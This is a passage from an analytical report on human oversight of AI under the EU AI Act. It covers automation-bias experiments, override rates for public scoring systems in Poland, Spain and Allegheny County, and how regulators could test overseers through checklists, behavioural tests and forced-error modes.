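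In a second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from the first inspector. The marks were all correct for three quarters of the session and then stopped, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, and first inspectors 8.9. Second inspectors found 34% of the nine unmarked targets, about the same as people working alone. Pairs again found about two thirds of the targets between them.

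The figures for pairs come from people who only thought they were working together. Their computers were not connected, and Cymek combined their results. Pairs also spent about twice as long on each image as one person did. No group worked alone with twice the time, so the gain could come from the extra time as much as from the second person. For an employer, halving the caseload could therefore work as well as hiring a second reviewer.

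Pairs did much worse in some earlier experiments that Cymek reviews, especially when two people watched an automated system at the same time. In two aviation studies, pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals. In chemical plant simulations, people checked the automation less when they had a partner, and in one simulation the two partners together checked no more of the automation's decisions than one person working alone. In a study of document checking, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors if the first reader was very reliable, but not if the first reader was careless.

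Results from double reading of mammograms in practice are also mixed. Some studies found that it detected slightly more cancers, one found no difference, and another found that the extra false alarms outweighed the benefit. Hiding the first radiologist's result from the second slightly increased both the detection rate and false alarms.

People who oversee AI are often checking a system that is usually right. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects on images of circuit boards. Half of them believed that a robot had inspected the boards first and marked what it found. The robot marked 95% of all defects correctly but missed five near the end. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2.

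Both groups had searched almost the whole surface of the boards without rushing. Cymek and colleagues suspect that students who inspected the boards after the robot looked for just as long but with less attention. An employer that monitors oversight by logging how long recruiters keep an application open would not detect such a drop in attention.

### Who can override when there are two reviewers

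The benefit of a second reviewer also depends on what happens when the two disagree. In the invented CV tool example, one recruiter corrects 9 of 50 errors and wrongly overrides 19 of 950 correct recommendations. Suppose a second recruiter with the same habits independently reviews every case.

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | New errors | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recruiter | 9 | 19 | −10 |
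| Two recruiters, either can override | 16 | 38 | −21 |
| Two recruiters, both must agree to override | 2 | Fewer than 1 | +1 |

If either recruiter can override the system alone, adding the second doubles the damage from false overrides and makes the overall result worse. If both must agree, they do almost no harm but correct almost nothing, at twice the cost in wages. Cymek's inspectors rarely raised false alarms, so they did well under a rule that required only one person's mark. An employer should therefore know how often its reviewers wrongly override the system before it adds more of them.

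### The two-person check in Article 14(5)

Under Article 14(5), two people must confirm a biometric match, so either can stop a false one. If each independently spots 40% of false matches, the pair stops 64%. The rule also makes them more likely to reject a correct match. If each wrongly rejects 2%, the pair rejects about 4%.

The article also requires the two people to verify the match "separately", and the safest reading is that neither sees the other's verdict before giving their own. A border officer who receives a match with a colleague's approval already attached is like Cymek's second inspector, who searched faster when someone else's marks were on the image. Differences in rank could make this worse. Interview studies that Cymek cites found that nurses and doctors who double-check doses sometimes defer to the more senior person, or neglect the check when they are short of time.

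Two officers who never speak to each other are still not fully independent, because both see the same match proposed by the same software. A false match that convinces one will probably convince the other. In the worst case, both accept exactly the same false matches, and the second officer adds nothing to the 40%.

How the deployer handles disagreement also matters. Suppose it asks a third person whenever the first two disagree, and acts on a match if two of the three confirm it. If each person still detects 40% of false matches, the three together would stop only 35%, fewer than one officer alone. Majority votes also lowered detection in the cancer-cell experiment.

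Cymek's results do not contradict Laux's doubts about pooling two people's judgements, because the inspectors did not have to agree and one person's find was enough. The two-person rule has the same advantage as long as a single refusal is final. However, none of these experiments used face matching, and the rule does nothing about people the software fails to match.

### Workload and time pressure

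Heavy workloads are one of the most plausible causes of poor oversight, but the evidence on them is somewhat indirect. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes for their attention. Practice alone did not prevent this, even among experts. The retail chain's recruiters screen applications between shifts on the shop floor, so this suggests giving them set time for oversight as well as a training course.

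Cymek cites one study in which people detected fewer of a machine's errors when they had other tasks to do, and another in which they cut back more on checking a machine partner when their workload was high. Cymek's own experiments also suggest that extra work reduces checking. Inspectors who saw a reliable partner's results checked much less when they had two other tasks, but did no worse than people working alone when inspection was their only task. However, the experiments also differed in other ways, and Cymek says that a proper test would use the same task with and without the extra work.

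Effort can also fall without any extra tasks. In the first letter-search experiment, inspectors spent 8.8 seconds on each image at the start of a session of about an hour and 6.9 seconds at the end. They did not find significantly fewer targets, so they may have become quicker at the task. The same trend could become a problem over a full working day.

Most of this research is about multitasking, but an employer wants to know how many more errors a recruiter would catch with three minutes per application instead of one. The CV experiment by Wilson and colleagues cannot be used to estimate this, because all participants had the same four minutes.

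### How this evidence compares with the evidence on interfaces

There is far more research on interfaces than on organisational measures. The studies of training, experience and accountability described here often had only a few dozen participants. The two large hiring experiments varied the AI's advice, not how an employer organised oversight.

Good experiments on organisational measures are scarce partly because they are hard to run. A researcher can randomly assign a new display to online volunteers in an afternoon, but cannot easily give them a secure job, a sympathetic manager or three years of experience. The shortage is therefore not evidence that the measures fail. Gaube and colleagues, who have reviewed research on both kinds of measure, write that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood".

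More research on a measure also does not necessarily mean more favourable results. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), for instance, doctors resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. By contrast, adding a second inspector raised the share of targets found from 40% to 71%, which is among the largest effects of any oversight measure. But that task did not involve AI, and nobody has shown that two recruiters reviewing an AI's ranking would gain as much.

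Comparing numbers across such different tasks cannot settle which kind of measure works better; that would take experiments that test both kinds on the same people, task and errors. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study on mammograms, comes close because it examined both on-screen explanations and attempts to influence radiologists' attitudes towards AI beforehand. But influencing attitudes is at most a small part of what an employer can do, and the pilot provides little evidence about the effects of caseloads, authority or a full training course.

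Another trial shows that an interface can help people who already have training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice was deliberately wrong in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of about 1 to 14 points. The score covers all six cases, so it does not show how much of the gain came from catching errors.

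That trial shows that a display can help trained doctors, but it doesn't show that a display is better than training, because everyone in it had training. Comparing the two would require four groups: display only, course only, both and neither. This design would also show whether the two measures reinforce each other, as they can in the error-correction formula.

A large employer, such as the retail chain, could run such an experiment itself. It could give recruiters in some regions a new display, cut caseloads in others, do both in a third set and change nothing in the rest. If it planted the same wrong scores everywhere and spent the same amount on each measure, it would learn which measure helps recruiters catch more errors and whether the gain lasts beyond the first few weeks.

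## How often people override AI in real deployments

Few experiments last long enough to show how people use an override option after months of working under deadlines and supervision. Some public authorities have used scoring systems under those conditions for years, and figures exist on how often staff departed from the output of three of these systems.

| System | What staff decide | How they override the system | How often they do |
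|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling of unemployed people, Poland | Which job-centre help a person may apply for | Change the profile and type a justification | 0.58% of profiles |
| VioGén, Spain | How much police protection a woman receives | Raise the risk level | About 5% of assessments |
| Family Screening Tool, Allegheny County, United States | Whether to investigate a report of child maltreatment | Get a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged report | 34% of flagged reports |

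The rates are not directly comparable, because the Spanish figure covers only increases and the American one covers only reports the tool flagged as most serious.

These are also fairly simple scoring systems. Martínez Garay (2025) argues in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* that VioGén falls outside the AI Act's definition of AI because it does not adapt after deployment, although the definition states only that a system "may" adapt. Staff still have much the same task as an overseer under Article 14. They receive an output, have other information about the case and can depart from the system's suggestion.

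### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how the software took eight answers from existing records, such as age and length of unemployment, and a counsellor filled in another 16 after an interview. About a third of people ended up in the third profile, which excluded them from most kinds of help. There was no appeal procedure, so the counsellor was the main check on mistakes.

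Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, or one or two per counsellor with an average caseload of 234 people. They evidently knew they could make changes, because 49.3% had done so at least once.

Counsellors had to justify each change in writing, and an on-screen message highlighted in green reminded them that the system recorded all changes. Accepting the profile took no extra work. Interviews were short, averaging 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds per question. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* also attributes the low rate mostly to lack of time, and partly to fear of trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

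The ministry told counsellors in its training material that they could change a profile if a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. This guidance presented the override as protection against dishonest claimants and gave counsellors little reason to look for faults in the algorithm.

The accuracy of the profiles is unlikely to explain why counsellors rarely intervened. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards because the data were unreliable and the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analyses. According to AlgorithmWatch, Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work,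 though GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) attributes this percentage to staff rather than job centres. But these criticisms do not identify which people had the wrong profile, so they cannot show whether the few overrides were right.

The official rate also missed some of the disagreement, because a counsellor who changed the answers to get a different profile was recorded as agreeing with the computer. One question asked what made it hard for the person to find work, and its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness. Some counsellors entered “too much competition” or “health restrictions” instead, and some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. A later study, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to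 overrule it openly, and that some worked around it.

A better interface could have removed part of the problem, for example by also asking counsellors to justify some of the profiles they accepted. But interviews would still have lasted five minutes, and counsellors might still have feared their supervisors.

The best evidence that organisation mattered is that practice varied between job centres that all used the same system. In many areas the computer's result effectively determined the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. AlgorithmWatch links this variation to local organisational culture. Nobody tested the on-screen warning, the written justification and the caseload separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

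Even a correct override might have achieved little. Moving someone out of the third profile let them apply for more kinds of help, but job centres lacked the money to help everyone eligible and tended to favour the most promising candidates. Such an override comes close to what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", a choice that only seems to make a difference.

Poland scrapped the system in 2019 for a different reason. The Constitutional Court had ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool could use.

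### Spain's VioGén

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, the police fill in a form and the VioGén system assigns a risk level. Each level comes with compulsory protection measures. The current protocol (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, *Instrucción 1/2025*, 2025) lets officers raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form does not capture, but makes no provision for lowering it.

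Spanish police officers reportedly keep the risk level that VioGén assigns in about 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes this figure to a 2014 study. Officials gave much the same figure in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Officers' behaviour may not have changed in that time, or the 2024 figure may just be the old one repeated.

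The New York Times also reports that 8% of women VioGén rated at "negligible" risk, and 14% of those it rated at "low" risk, later reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the police had assessed, 55 of the women had one of those two ratings.

Most women receive low ratings, so these numbers are less damning than they sound. In a sample of 407 cases that Martínez Garay describes, 90% were at the two lowest levels. If that was typical, these levels accounted for 90% of cases but only 56% of the killings reviewed, so the ratings did carry some information. To prevent those 55 deaths by overriding the system, officers would have had to identify these women among a very large number with the same ratings.

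It is also hard to tell when a risk rating is wrong. If "low" means a 14% chance of further harm, harm to 14% of the women rated low is what the rating predicts. A fairer test of officers' judgement would compare women whose rating they raised with women who had the same original rating but whose rating they left unchanged. If the first group suffered more violence, the officers had probably noticed something that the form did not capture.

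When an officer raises a woman's risk level, she also gets more protection, which complicates this comparison. If the protection prevents an attack, a justified override looks like a false alarm afterwards.

To estimate the effect of protection, one study looked at 194 cases that the police had closed without protecting the woman, even though VioGén had found some risk. The rate of repeat violence was 38.7%, compared with 13.6% in cases with protection. But the police had later reopened all 194 cases because of a new report, so the comparison probably overstates how much protection helps.

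The upward-only rule reflects a choice by VioGén's designers to accept many false alarms in order to miss few women in danger. In a study of 7,147 new reports, only 17% of women rated at medium risk or higher reported further violence within about ten months. This may be sensible for police protection, which restricts the accused man very little. The false alarms matter more if a judge relies on the rating when deciding whether to restrict his freedom. A rule that allows only increases would also fit awkwardly with Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act.

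There is some evidence that working conditions affect how often officers override the system. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* is an external audit that the consultancy Eticas carried out by reverse engineering after the ministry did not act on its offer of an internal one. According to audit findings reproduced in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the risk level less often when they feel overworked. The findings also include a warning that, without clear instructions on when to intervene, a woman's rating could depend on which officer handles her case. Lighter caseloads and clearer guidance might therefore lead to more overrides, but an increase would not show that the additional overrides were correct.

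The authorities have put much of their effort into changing the system's output. In 2019 they added a separate scale for the risk of homicide. If this scale shows a high risk, the software automatically raises a woman from one of the two lowest risk levels to medium or high. A larger overhaul came later, after criticism of the system's effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new version, VioGén-2, has run since October 2024. A new protocol, which took effect in mid-2025, abolished the lowest risk level, as the Spanish trade union CCOO notes.

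These changes could lower the override rate even as protection improves. Officers who disagreed with the lowest rating used to have to raise it by hand, but the system now rates every woman "low" or above.

As an organisational measure, the protocol also requires officers to tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it. This could expose errors, because a woman who knows why the police consider her to be at low risk can point out a threat that the form missed. However, only 35% of the women whom Eticas interviewed had known their score, though its sample was not representative.

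### Catalonia's prisons

In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate several risks, including whether a prisoner will commit another violent offence. Martínez Garay found that it identifies low-risk prisoners fairly well but wrongly rates many others as high-risk. The people who run the tool seem to know this, and they appear to agree that a low rating can justify more freedom but a high one should not automatically lead to harsher conditions.

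Caution among prison staff may not be enough, because the courts review decisions about how prisoners serve their sentences. Prosecutors tend to give great weight to medium and high ratings without considering how often those ratings are wrong. A clearer display for prison staff would not solve this unless the court also received the information about errors. Martínez Garay recommends clear guidelines and better knowledge of the tool's limits among judges and prosecutors, which are mainly organisational measures.

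Catalonia also publishes anonymised data on RisCanvi, and an external audit appeared in 2024. Outside researchers can therefore compare ratings with what prisoners later did. Martínez Garay's team could not do the same for VioGén, because the data it received from the interior ministry did not show which women had suffered further violence.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an unusually good test of whether staff notice errors. Since August 2016, the county's hotline workers have had a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The tool labels the most serious reports "mandatory", but a worker can still drop one if a supervisor agrees.

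For a time, faulty database queries fed wrong information into the tool, often zeros in place of the recorded values. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with recalculated ones. Most were the same or close, but some differed enough to add or remove the "mandatory" label.

Workers did not investigate 43% of the reports that were wrongly given the label, compared with 34% of all labelled reports. Wrongly labelled reports may often have had scores just above the threshold, and workers may have been readier to drop those than reports with the highest scores, which could explain part of the gap.

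The results for scores that were too low are more convincing. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated reports that should have carried the "mandatory" label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

Later outcomes suggest that these were good decisions. When workers investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, but only 15% of the others.

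The tool had some influence on the workers' decisions. They investigated 71% of "mandatory" reports after it was introduced, compared with 58% of the reports that would have qualified as "mandatory" before.

The recalculated score is itself only a prediction, so comparing workers' decisions with it does not fully establish whether they were right. A worker may have had good reasons to depart from the score, such as what the caller said. The study shows that workers partly corrected for a computing fault, but not that they knew which children were in danger.

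De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers could still open the original records, which contained the correct information, and they had time to read them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool was introduced. Access to the records is a technical feature, while the other two reasons depend on staffing and experience. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test the reasons separately, and they ask whether people hired after the tool's introduction would do as well.

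The tool gave a score without explanation. Showing workers the information behind the score might have exposed the false zeros. But it might also have discouraged them from opening the original records, and they would then probably have missed more children at risk. The county has since fixed the faulty queries.

### Alerts that staff dismiss

People can also override software too often. Hospital prescribing software can warn doctors about an allergy or a dangerous drug combination, but doctors often dismiss large numbers of these warnings. People who see too many unhelpful warnings tend to stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

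Even if most of these dismissals are correct, the wrong ones can be dangerous. Suppose a hospital's software issues 1,000 warnings, only 50 of which matter, and doctors dismiss 900. At least 850 of the dismissals, or about 94%, are correct, but the other 50 could be all the warnings that mattered.

In this example, giving doctors more time would be expensive, and 95% of the warnings they read would still be useless. Changing the software to remove the least useful warnings should help more. Someone still has to decide which ones to remove, though, and a hospital that fears lawsuits may prefer to keep them all. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat the same mistake, so useless warnings may also make doctors less likely to act on the useful ones.

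### What an override rate can show

An override rate combines two kinds of decision:

Override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × share of those that staff override) + (share that are right × share of those that staff override)

The records give only the total, so a low rate alone cannot distinguish an accurate system from deferential or fearful staff.

But staff cannot have corrected more errors than the total number of overrides, even if every override was right. The table shows the largest share of errors they could have corrected at the Polish and Spanish override rates, for different assumptions about how often a system is wrong.

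| Outputs that are wrong | Most errors corrected if staff override 0.58% | Most errors corrected if staff override 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58% | 100% |
| 5% | 12% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 50% |
| 20% | 3% | 25% |

If the Polish software gave one person in ten the wrong profile, counsellors openly corrected at most 6% of its mistakes. They could have corrected at least half only if fewer than 1.2% of the profiles were wrong, which is hard to believe of a tool with such basic flaws. The Polish rate is therefore fairly strong evidence that the override failed as a safeguard, but it doesn't show why. The Spanish rate is harder to interpret, because the 5% could include most of the serious underestimates or hardly any.

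A high override rate is even weaker evidence about errors, as the hospital example shows. It suggests that staff are willing to disagree, but they may do so for reasons other than accuracy. According to GISWatch, some Polish counsellors changed profiles to meet the unemployed person's expectations.

Changes in the override rate can be more informative than its level. If a job centre stopped requiring counsellors to justify overrides in writing and the rate rose from 0.6% to 4%, the requirement had probably been deterring them. To check whether the extra overrides were right, the centre could ask experienced counsellors to reassess a random sample of cases without seeing the software's result or the first counsellor's decision. The sample would need to include both accepted and changed profiles, because any software errors the first counsellor missed would be among the accepted ones.

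## Whether regulators can verify each kind of measure

An inspector can test the stop button on a CV-screening tool before anyone buys the product. But that test won't show whether recruiters at a retail chain will have time to press it, which depends on their caseloads and managers. An inspector would have to check those at the chain, and they may change the following month. Companies that have to prove compliance may therefore favour technical measures even where organisational ones would prevent more harm.

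### Checks before and after sale

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. It must then declare conformity, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database, according to Data Protection Report. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the provider assesses its own system under Annex VI, while a notified body, an officially designated outside assessor, does so under Annex VII. Article 43 assigns hiring tools to self-assessment under Annex VI, so no outsider has to examine the CV tool before the chain starts using it.

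This assessment covers only the documentation of organisational measures. The provider can show that its instructions for use recommend a weekly sample of rejected applications and a maximum caseload, but it may not yet have a customer to follow them. After the sale, Article 26 obliges the chain to follow the instructions and assign competent overseers, but no one has to assess the staffing of a private employer like the chain before it uses the system.

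From then on, regulators rely on market surveillance, in which national authorities investigate systems already on sale or in use. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the Federal Network Agency is Germany's central supervisory and complaints authority, while the financial regulator BaFin covers AI in regulated financial services. An authority could ask the chain about training and workloads. But if the provider has 300 customers, the authority can inspect the product once for all of them, whereas checking their staffing would take 300 inspections. The staffing findings would also go out of date whenever a manager left or applications surged before Christmas.

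Some organisational measures are easy to check. If a recruitment tool's automatic logs show when a recruiter opened and closed each application, a regulator could calculate the review times remotely. An average of eight seconds would be hard to defend, although long review times would not prove that recruiters were paying attention. It is much harder to verify that recruiters have the authority to override the tool, because managers who discourage overrides are unlikely to do so in writing.

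Some technical measures are also hard to check. An inspector can see that a system displays a confidence score, but needs test data to find out whether the score is accurate and needs to observe people using the system to find out whether the score changes their decisions.

### What assessors inspect and what they test

Buscemi and colleagues matched the Act's requirements to verification methods, which they divided into controls and tests. Controls check things like governance, documentation and safeguards, while tests measure how a system performs under specified conditions. All seven methods for verifying human oversight are controls.

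| Oversight item | What the assessor confirms | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Manual override | A person can take control at any time | Technical |
| Supervisory control | Operators are able to supervise the system and intervene | Both |
| Strategic governance | The organisation has defined and documented its oversight | Organisational |
| Audit trails | Tamper-evident logs record the system's actions | Technical |
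| Informed consent | Users receive clear information and can refuse | Concerns users' choices |
| User preferences | The system adapts to users' settings | Concerns users' choices |
| Opt-in and opt-out | Users can switch AI functions on or off | Concerns users' choices |

The last three have little to do with an overseer catching errors. None of the seven specifically covers overseers' training, workload or protection from reprisals, although an assessor might look at these under governance.

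For technical robustness, by contrast, five of the seven methods are tests, including stress tests and deliberate fault injection. An assessor using this mapping would therefore find out how the software handles faults, but not how well the recruiter deals with them. A test could also show whether operators are "able to supervise" a system, and an assessor could add one, since Buscemi and colleagues present their mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

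The wording of Article 14 does not explain why all the oversight methods are controls. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements, which four raters classified. Of the 12 requirements in Article 14, the raters classified eight as addressing risks specific to AI and four as requiring a process. They classified none as documentation, compared with 14 of the 16 in Article 13, most of which concern the content of the instructions for use.

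Schnitzer and colleagues derived a set of risks from Article 14. An assessor can check the product itself for some of them, such as a missing stop function. Others, such as automation bias, appear only when a person works with the system. The exact number of each kind is somewhat uncertain, because all four raters were AI engineers or researchers from the same institution, and they agreed least about which requirements address AI-specific risks.

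### Checklists and tests of overseers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 position paper by Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum, describes two contrasting ways to check compliance. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm, for example, that a stop button exists and that the overseer has received adequate training and a warning about the tendency to trust AI too much.

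Auditors already work this way in other fields, and a small company could afford it. But a recruiter can complete the training, know about automation bias and still accept every wrong score. It is also unclear how often auditors should repeat the check and where the list should end, since it could include any number of items on overseers' skills or shift lengths.

Official bodies and researchers are already producing such lists. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in May 2026. For recruitment, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to develop guiding questions for providers in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They describe meeting the Act's technical requirements as only "a first level of conformity",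 because full compliance also depends on organisational procedures suited to the sector. They also warn that a provider that builds its tool on another company's language model may be unable to get the information it needs to show compliance. Without that information, even technical measures may be difficult to verify.

The alternative is to test the overseers by having them monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice errors, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs. This test measures the outcome the law is meant to achieve, and researchers can use it to compare technical and organisational measures on equal terms.

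Testing human oversight through behavioural studies is also expensive. Companies would need people who can design and interpret the studies, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. They might have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Langer, Lazar and Baum add that reliable conclusions often take several studies, so requirements may have to draw on meta-analyses.

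One proposal is to combine checklists with tests, for example by testing overseers when a checklist gives unclear results. But this could miss a deployer with perfect records and inattentive overseers, because its checklist results would be clear. Authorities could avoid this by testing a random sample of deployers, or by concentrating tests on uses where errors do the most harm.

### A sample test

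Suppose the provider of the CV tool wants to know whether a new display helps recruiters catch errors. The display shows the relevant line of the application next to the qualification the tool extracted from it. A test could work like this:

1. The testers choose 400 past applications, including 20 for which the tool's recommendation was wrong. Experienced recruiters settle the right answers beforehand without seeing the tool's output.
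2. The testers randomly assign other recruiters to the old or the new screen and give them their normal time limits.
3. Before anyone starts, the testers fix a pass mark. Recruiters with the new display must on average correct at least half of the errors, correct more errors than they create, and have a better net effect than recruiters with the old screen.
4. The testers count the corrected errors and the false overrides in each group.

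The table shows invented averages per recruiter, including a third group that saw a general warning next to every score.

| Screen | Errors corrected (of 20) | False overrides (of 380 correct outputs) | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old screen | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| New display | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| General warning | 12 | 15 | −3 |

The new display passes. Recruiters correct the most errors with the general warning, but it fails because they also reject too many good recommendations. If the provider had chosen the pass mark after the test, it could have counted only corrected errors and called the warning a success.

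A small test can give a very uncertain result. If the hotel's only recruiter corrects 12 of the 20 errors, the recruiter's true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Reviewing the 400 applications takes almost seven hours at a minute each. If the tool were wrong only 1% of the time, the testers would need 2,000 applications to include 20 errors, which would take each recruiter about 33 hours. The testers could save time by making errors more common than in daily use, but the prevalence effect would probably make the recruiters look better than they are.

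The same design works for some organisational measures. The testers could keep the old screen and halve one group's caseload, or add a second reviewer. A manager who dislikes overrides is harder to simulate, because recruiters know that a test decision will not leave a real vacancy unfilled. Planting errors in their daily work would show more about how this pressure affects them.

### Why there is no agreed pass mark

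The Act requires effective oversight but sets no minimum rate for detecting errors and no maximum rate for false overrides. Correcting half of the errors might be a real improvement in shortlisting job applicants but unacceptable in setting insulin doses. How to weigh missed errors against false overrides is also partly a value judgement.

Even within hiring, the percentage of planted errors that recruiters catch means little unless every company uses equally difficult cases. Most recruiters would notice a score of 5 out of 100 for an obviously qualified applicant, but far fewer would notice a score that was ten points too low. A company could therefore pass by planting obvious errors. A regulator could publish a standard set of cases, but employers might then train their recruiters on it. The limit on false overrides would also have to be stricter for more accurate tools.

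For some risks, there is no agreed right answer. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once, so testers may disagree about whether an overseer should have intervened. It is also hard to say how aware of automation bias an overseer must be, or how to measure that awareness.

Regulators could instead require only that overseers correct more errors than they create. This avoids choosing a universal percentage, but the standard is very low, since a recruiter could meet it by correcting one error in 100 and never wrongly overriding the tool.

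Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without a standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its own after the fact as the best possible. The lack of a standard may also lead small businesses without a compliance department to avoid using AI, because they cannot tell what the law requires.

### What the guidance asks for

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 only help companies work out whether a system is high-risk, and do not settle whether regulators can verify each kind of measure. The Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers.

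Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a more detailed guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025), developed from a Spanish pilot in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. The guide is not legally binding. The version of 10 December 2025 predates the Omnibus, and AESIA planned to update it once the Omnibus became law.

AESIA recommends five measures. Two are mainly technical: designing the system to meet the Act's other requirements, and giving overseers an interface for monitoring it. The main organisational measure is a governance model covering roles, procedures, risk management and training, with an assessment of what people have learned. The other two combine both kinds: deciding how much the system may do without a person's approval, and including a "forced error" mode.

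In this mode, the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test the people who will oversee it. For example, it might propose an unsafe insulin dose that a doctor would have to notice and correct. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it for training and before the system goes live. The guide sets no pass mark. It restricts the mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. This precaution is sensible for insulin, but it means the test may not show whether the doctor would catch the same error at the end of a busy clinic.

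AESIA also lists 32 items of documentation that could help show compliance. Twenty are for the provider, 11 for the deployer and one for both. Twenty-four items describe how the system meets the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and cybersecurity, or how people can monitor whether it does through the interface. Three describe governance models. Only one, a manual, concerns the forced-error mode. The list includes no record of how many planted errors the overseers caught.

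For most high-risk uses, the guide recommends that a person validate each of the system's actions, even when there are many. An authority can easily check that someone signed off on each action, but not that they reviewed it. The guide sets no maximum caseload or minimum review time.

The European draft standard could eventually carry more legal weight. If the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it will become a harmonised standard, and providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Human oversight was originally part of prEN 18229-1, and VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) still used that number in February. Part 1 now covers only logging, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry for the draft by the European standards body CEN. Oversight has moved to Part 3, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards institute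 DIN published as a draft on 7 August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October as the deadline for public comments.

The draft standard's table of contents, published by DIN, includes both kinds of measure. Technical clauses cover functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs and for bringing the system to a safe state. Others cover more organisational matters, such as overload, the review of oversight assignments, training material, and the competence of people who check biometric matches. The table also lists conditions for measures that the deployer implements. But the draft is mainly intended for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The CV tool's provider can use such a standard to decide what to recommend to the chain, but the standard cannot establish whether the chain's recruiters have enough time.

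One clause in the draft on biometric identification is headed "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which suggests that the software would have to withhold a match until people had reviewed it. An inspector could test such a lock before sale, but the quality of the review would still depend on the reviewers. The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, though the whole subject takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for a detailed procedure or for pass marks suited to different uses.

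ISO/IEC 42105 is international guidance on human oversight of AI. In June 2026, ISO's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* listed it as under publication, although the French version of the page showed it as a final draft awaiting approval. The guidance covers human control and monitoring throughout a system's life and is meant for all types of organisations, so its scope could include both technical and organisational measures. Because it is not a European harmonised standard, following it would not in itself give a presumption of conformity with the Act.

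| | AESIA's guide | prEN 18229-3 | ISO/IEC 42105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest known status | Version of December 2025 | Draft; comments closed in October 2026 | Under publication in June 2026 |
| Main audience | Providers and deployers | Mainly providers | All organisations |
| Technical measures | Interface, stop function, forced-error mode | Override and safe-state functions | Within its scope |
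| Organisational measures | Governance, procedures, training | Overload, training material, reviewers' competence | Within its scope |
| Presumption of conformity | No | Only once cited in the Official Journal | No |

The European standard may not be ready before the high-risk rules apply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the postponed dates for these rules are fixed regardless of when the standards are published. The provider of the CV tool may therefore have to decide for itself, by December 2027, what counts as effective oversight.

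Authorities could still ask for results as well as manuals. A deployer that has used a forced-error mode should be able to tell authorities how many planted errors its overseers saw and how many they corrected. It could also count how often the overseers overrode correct outputs in the same sessions.
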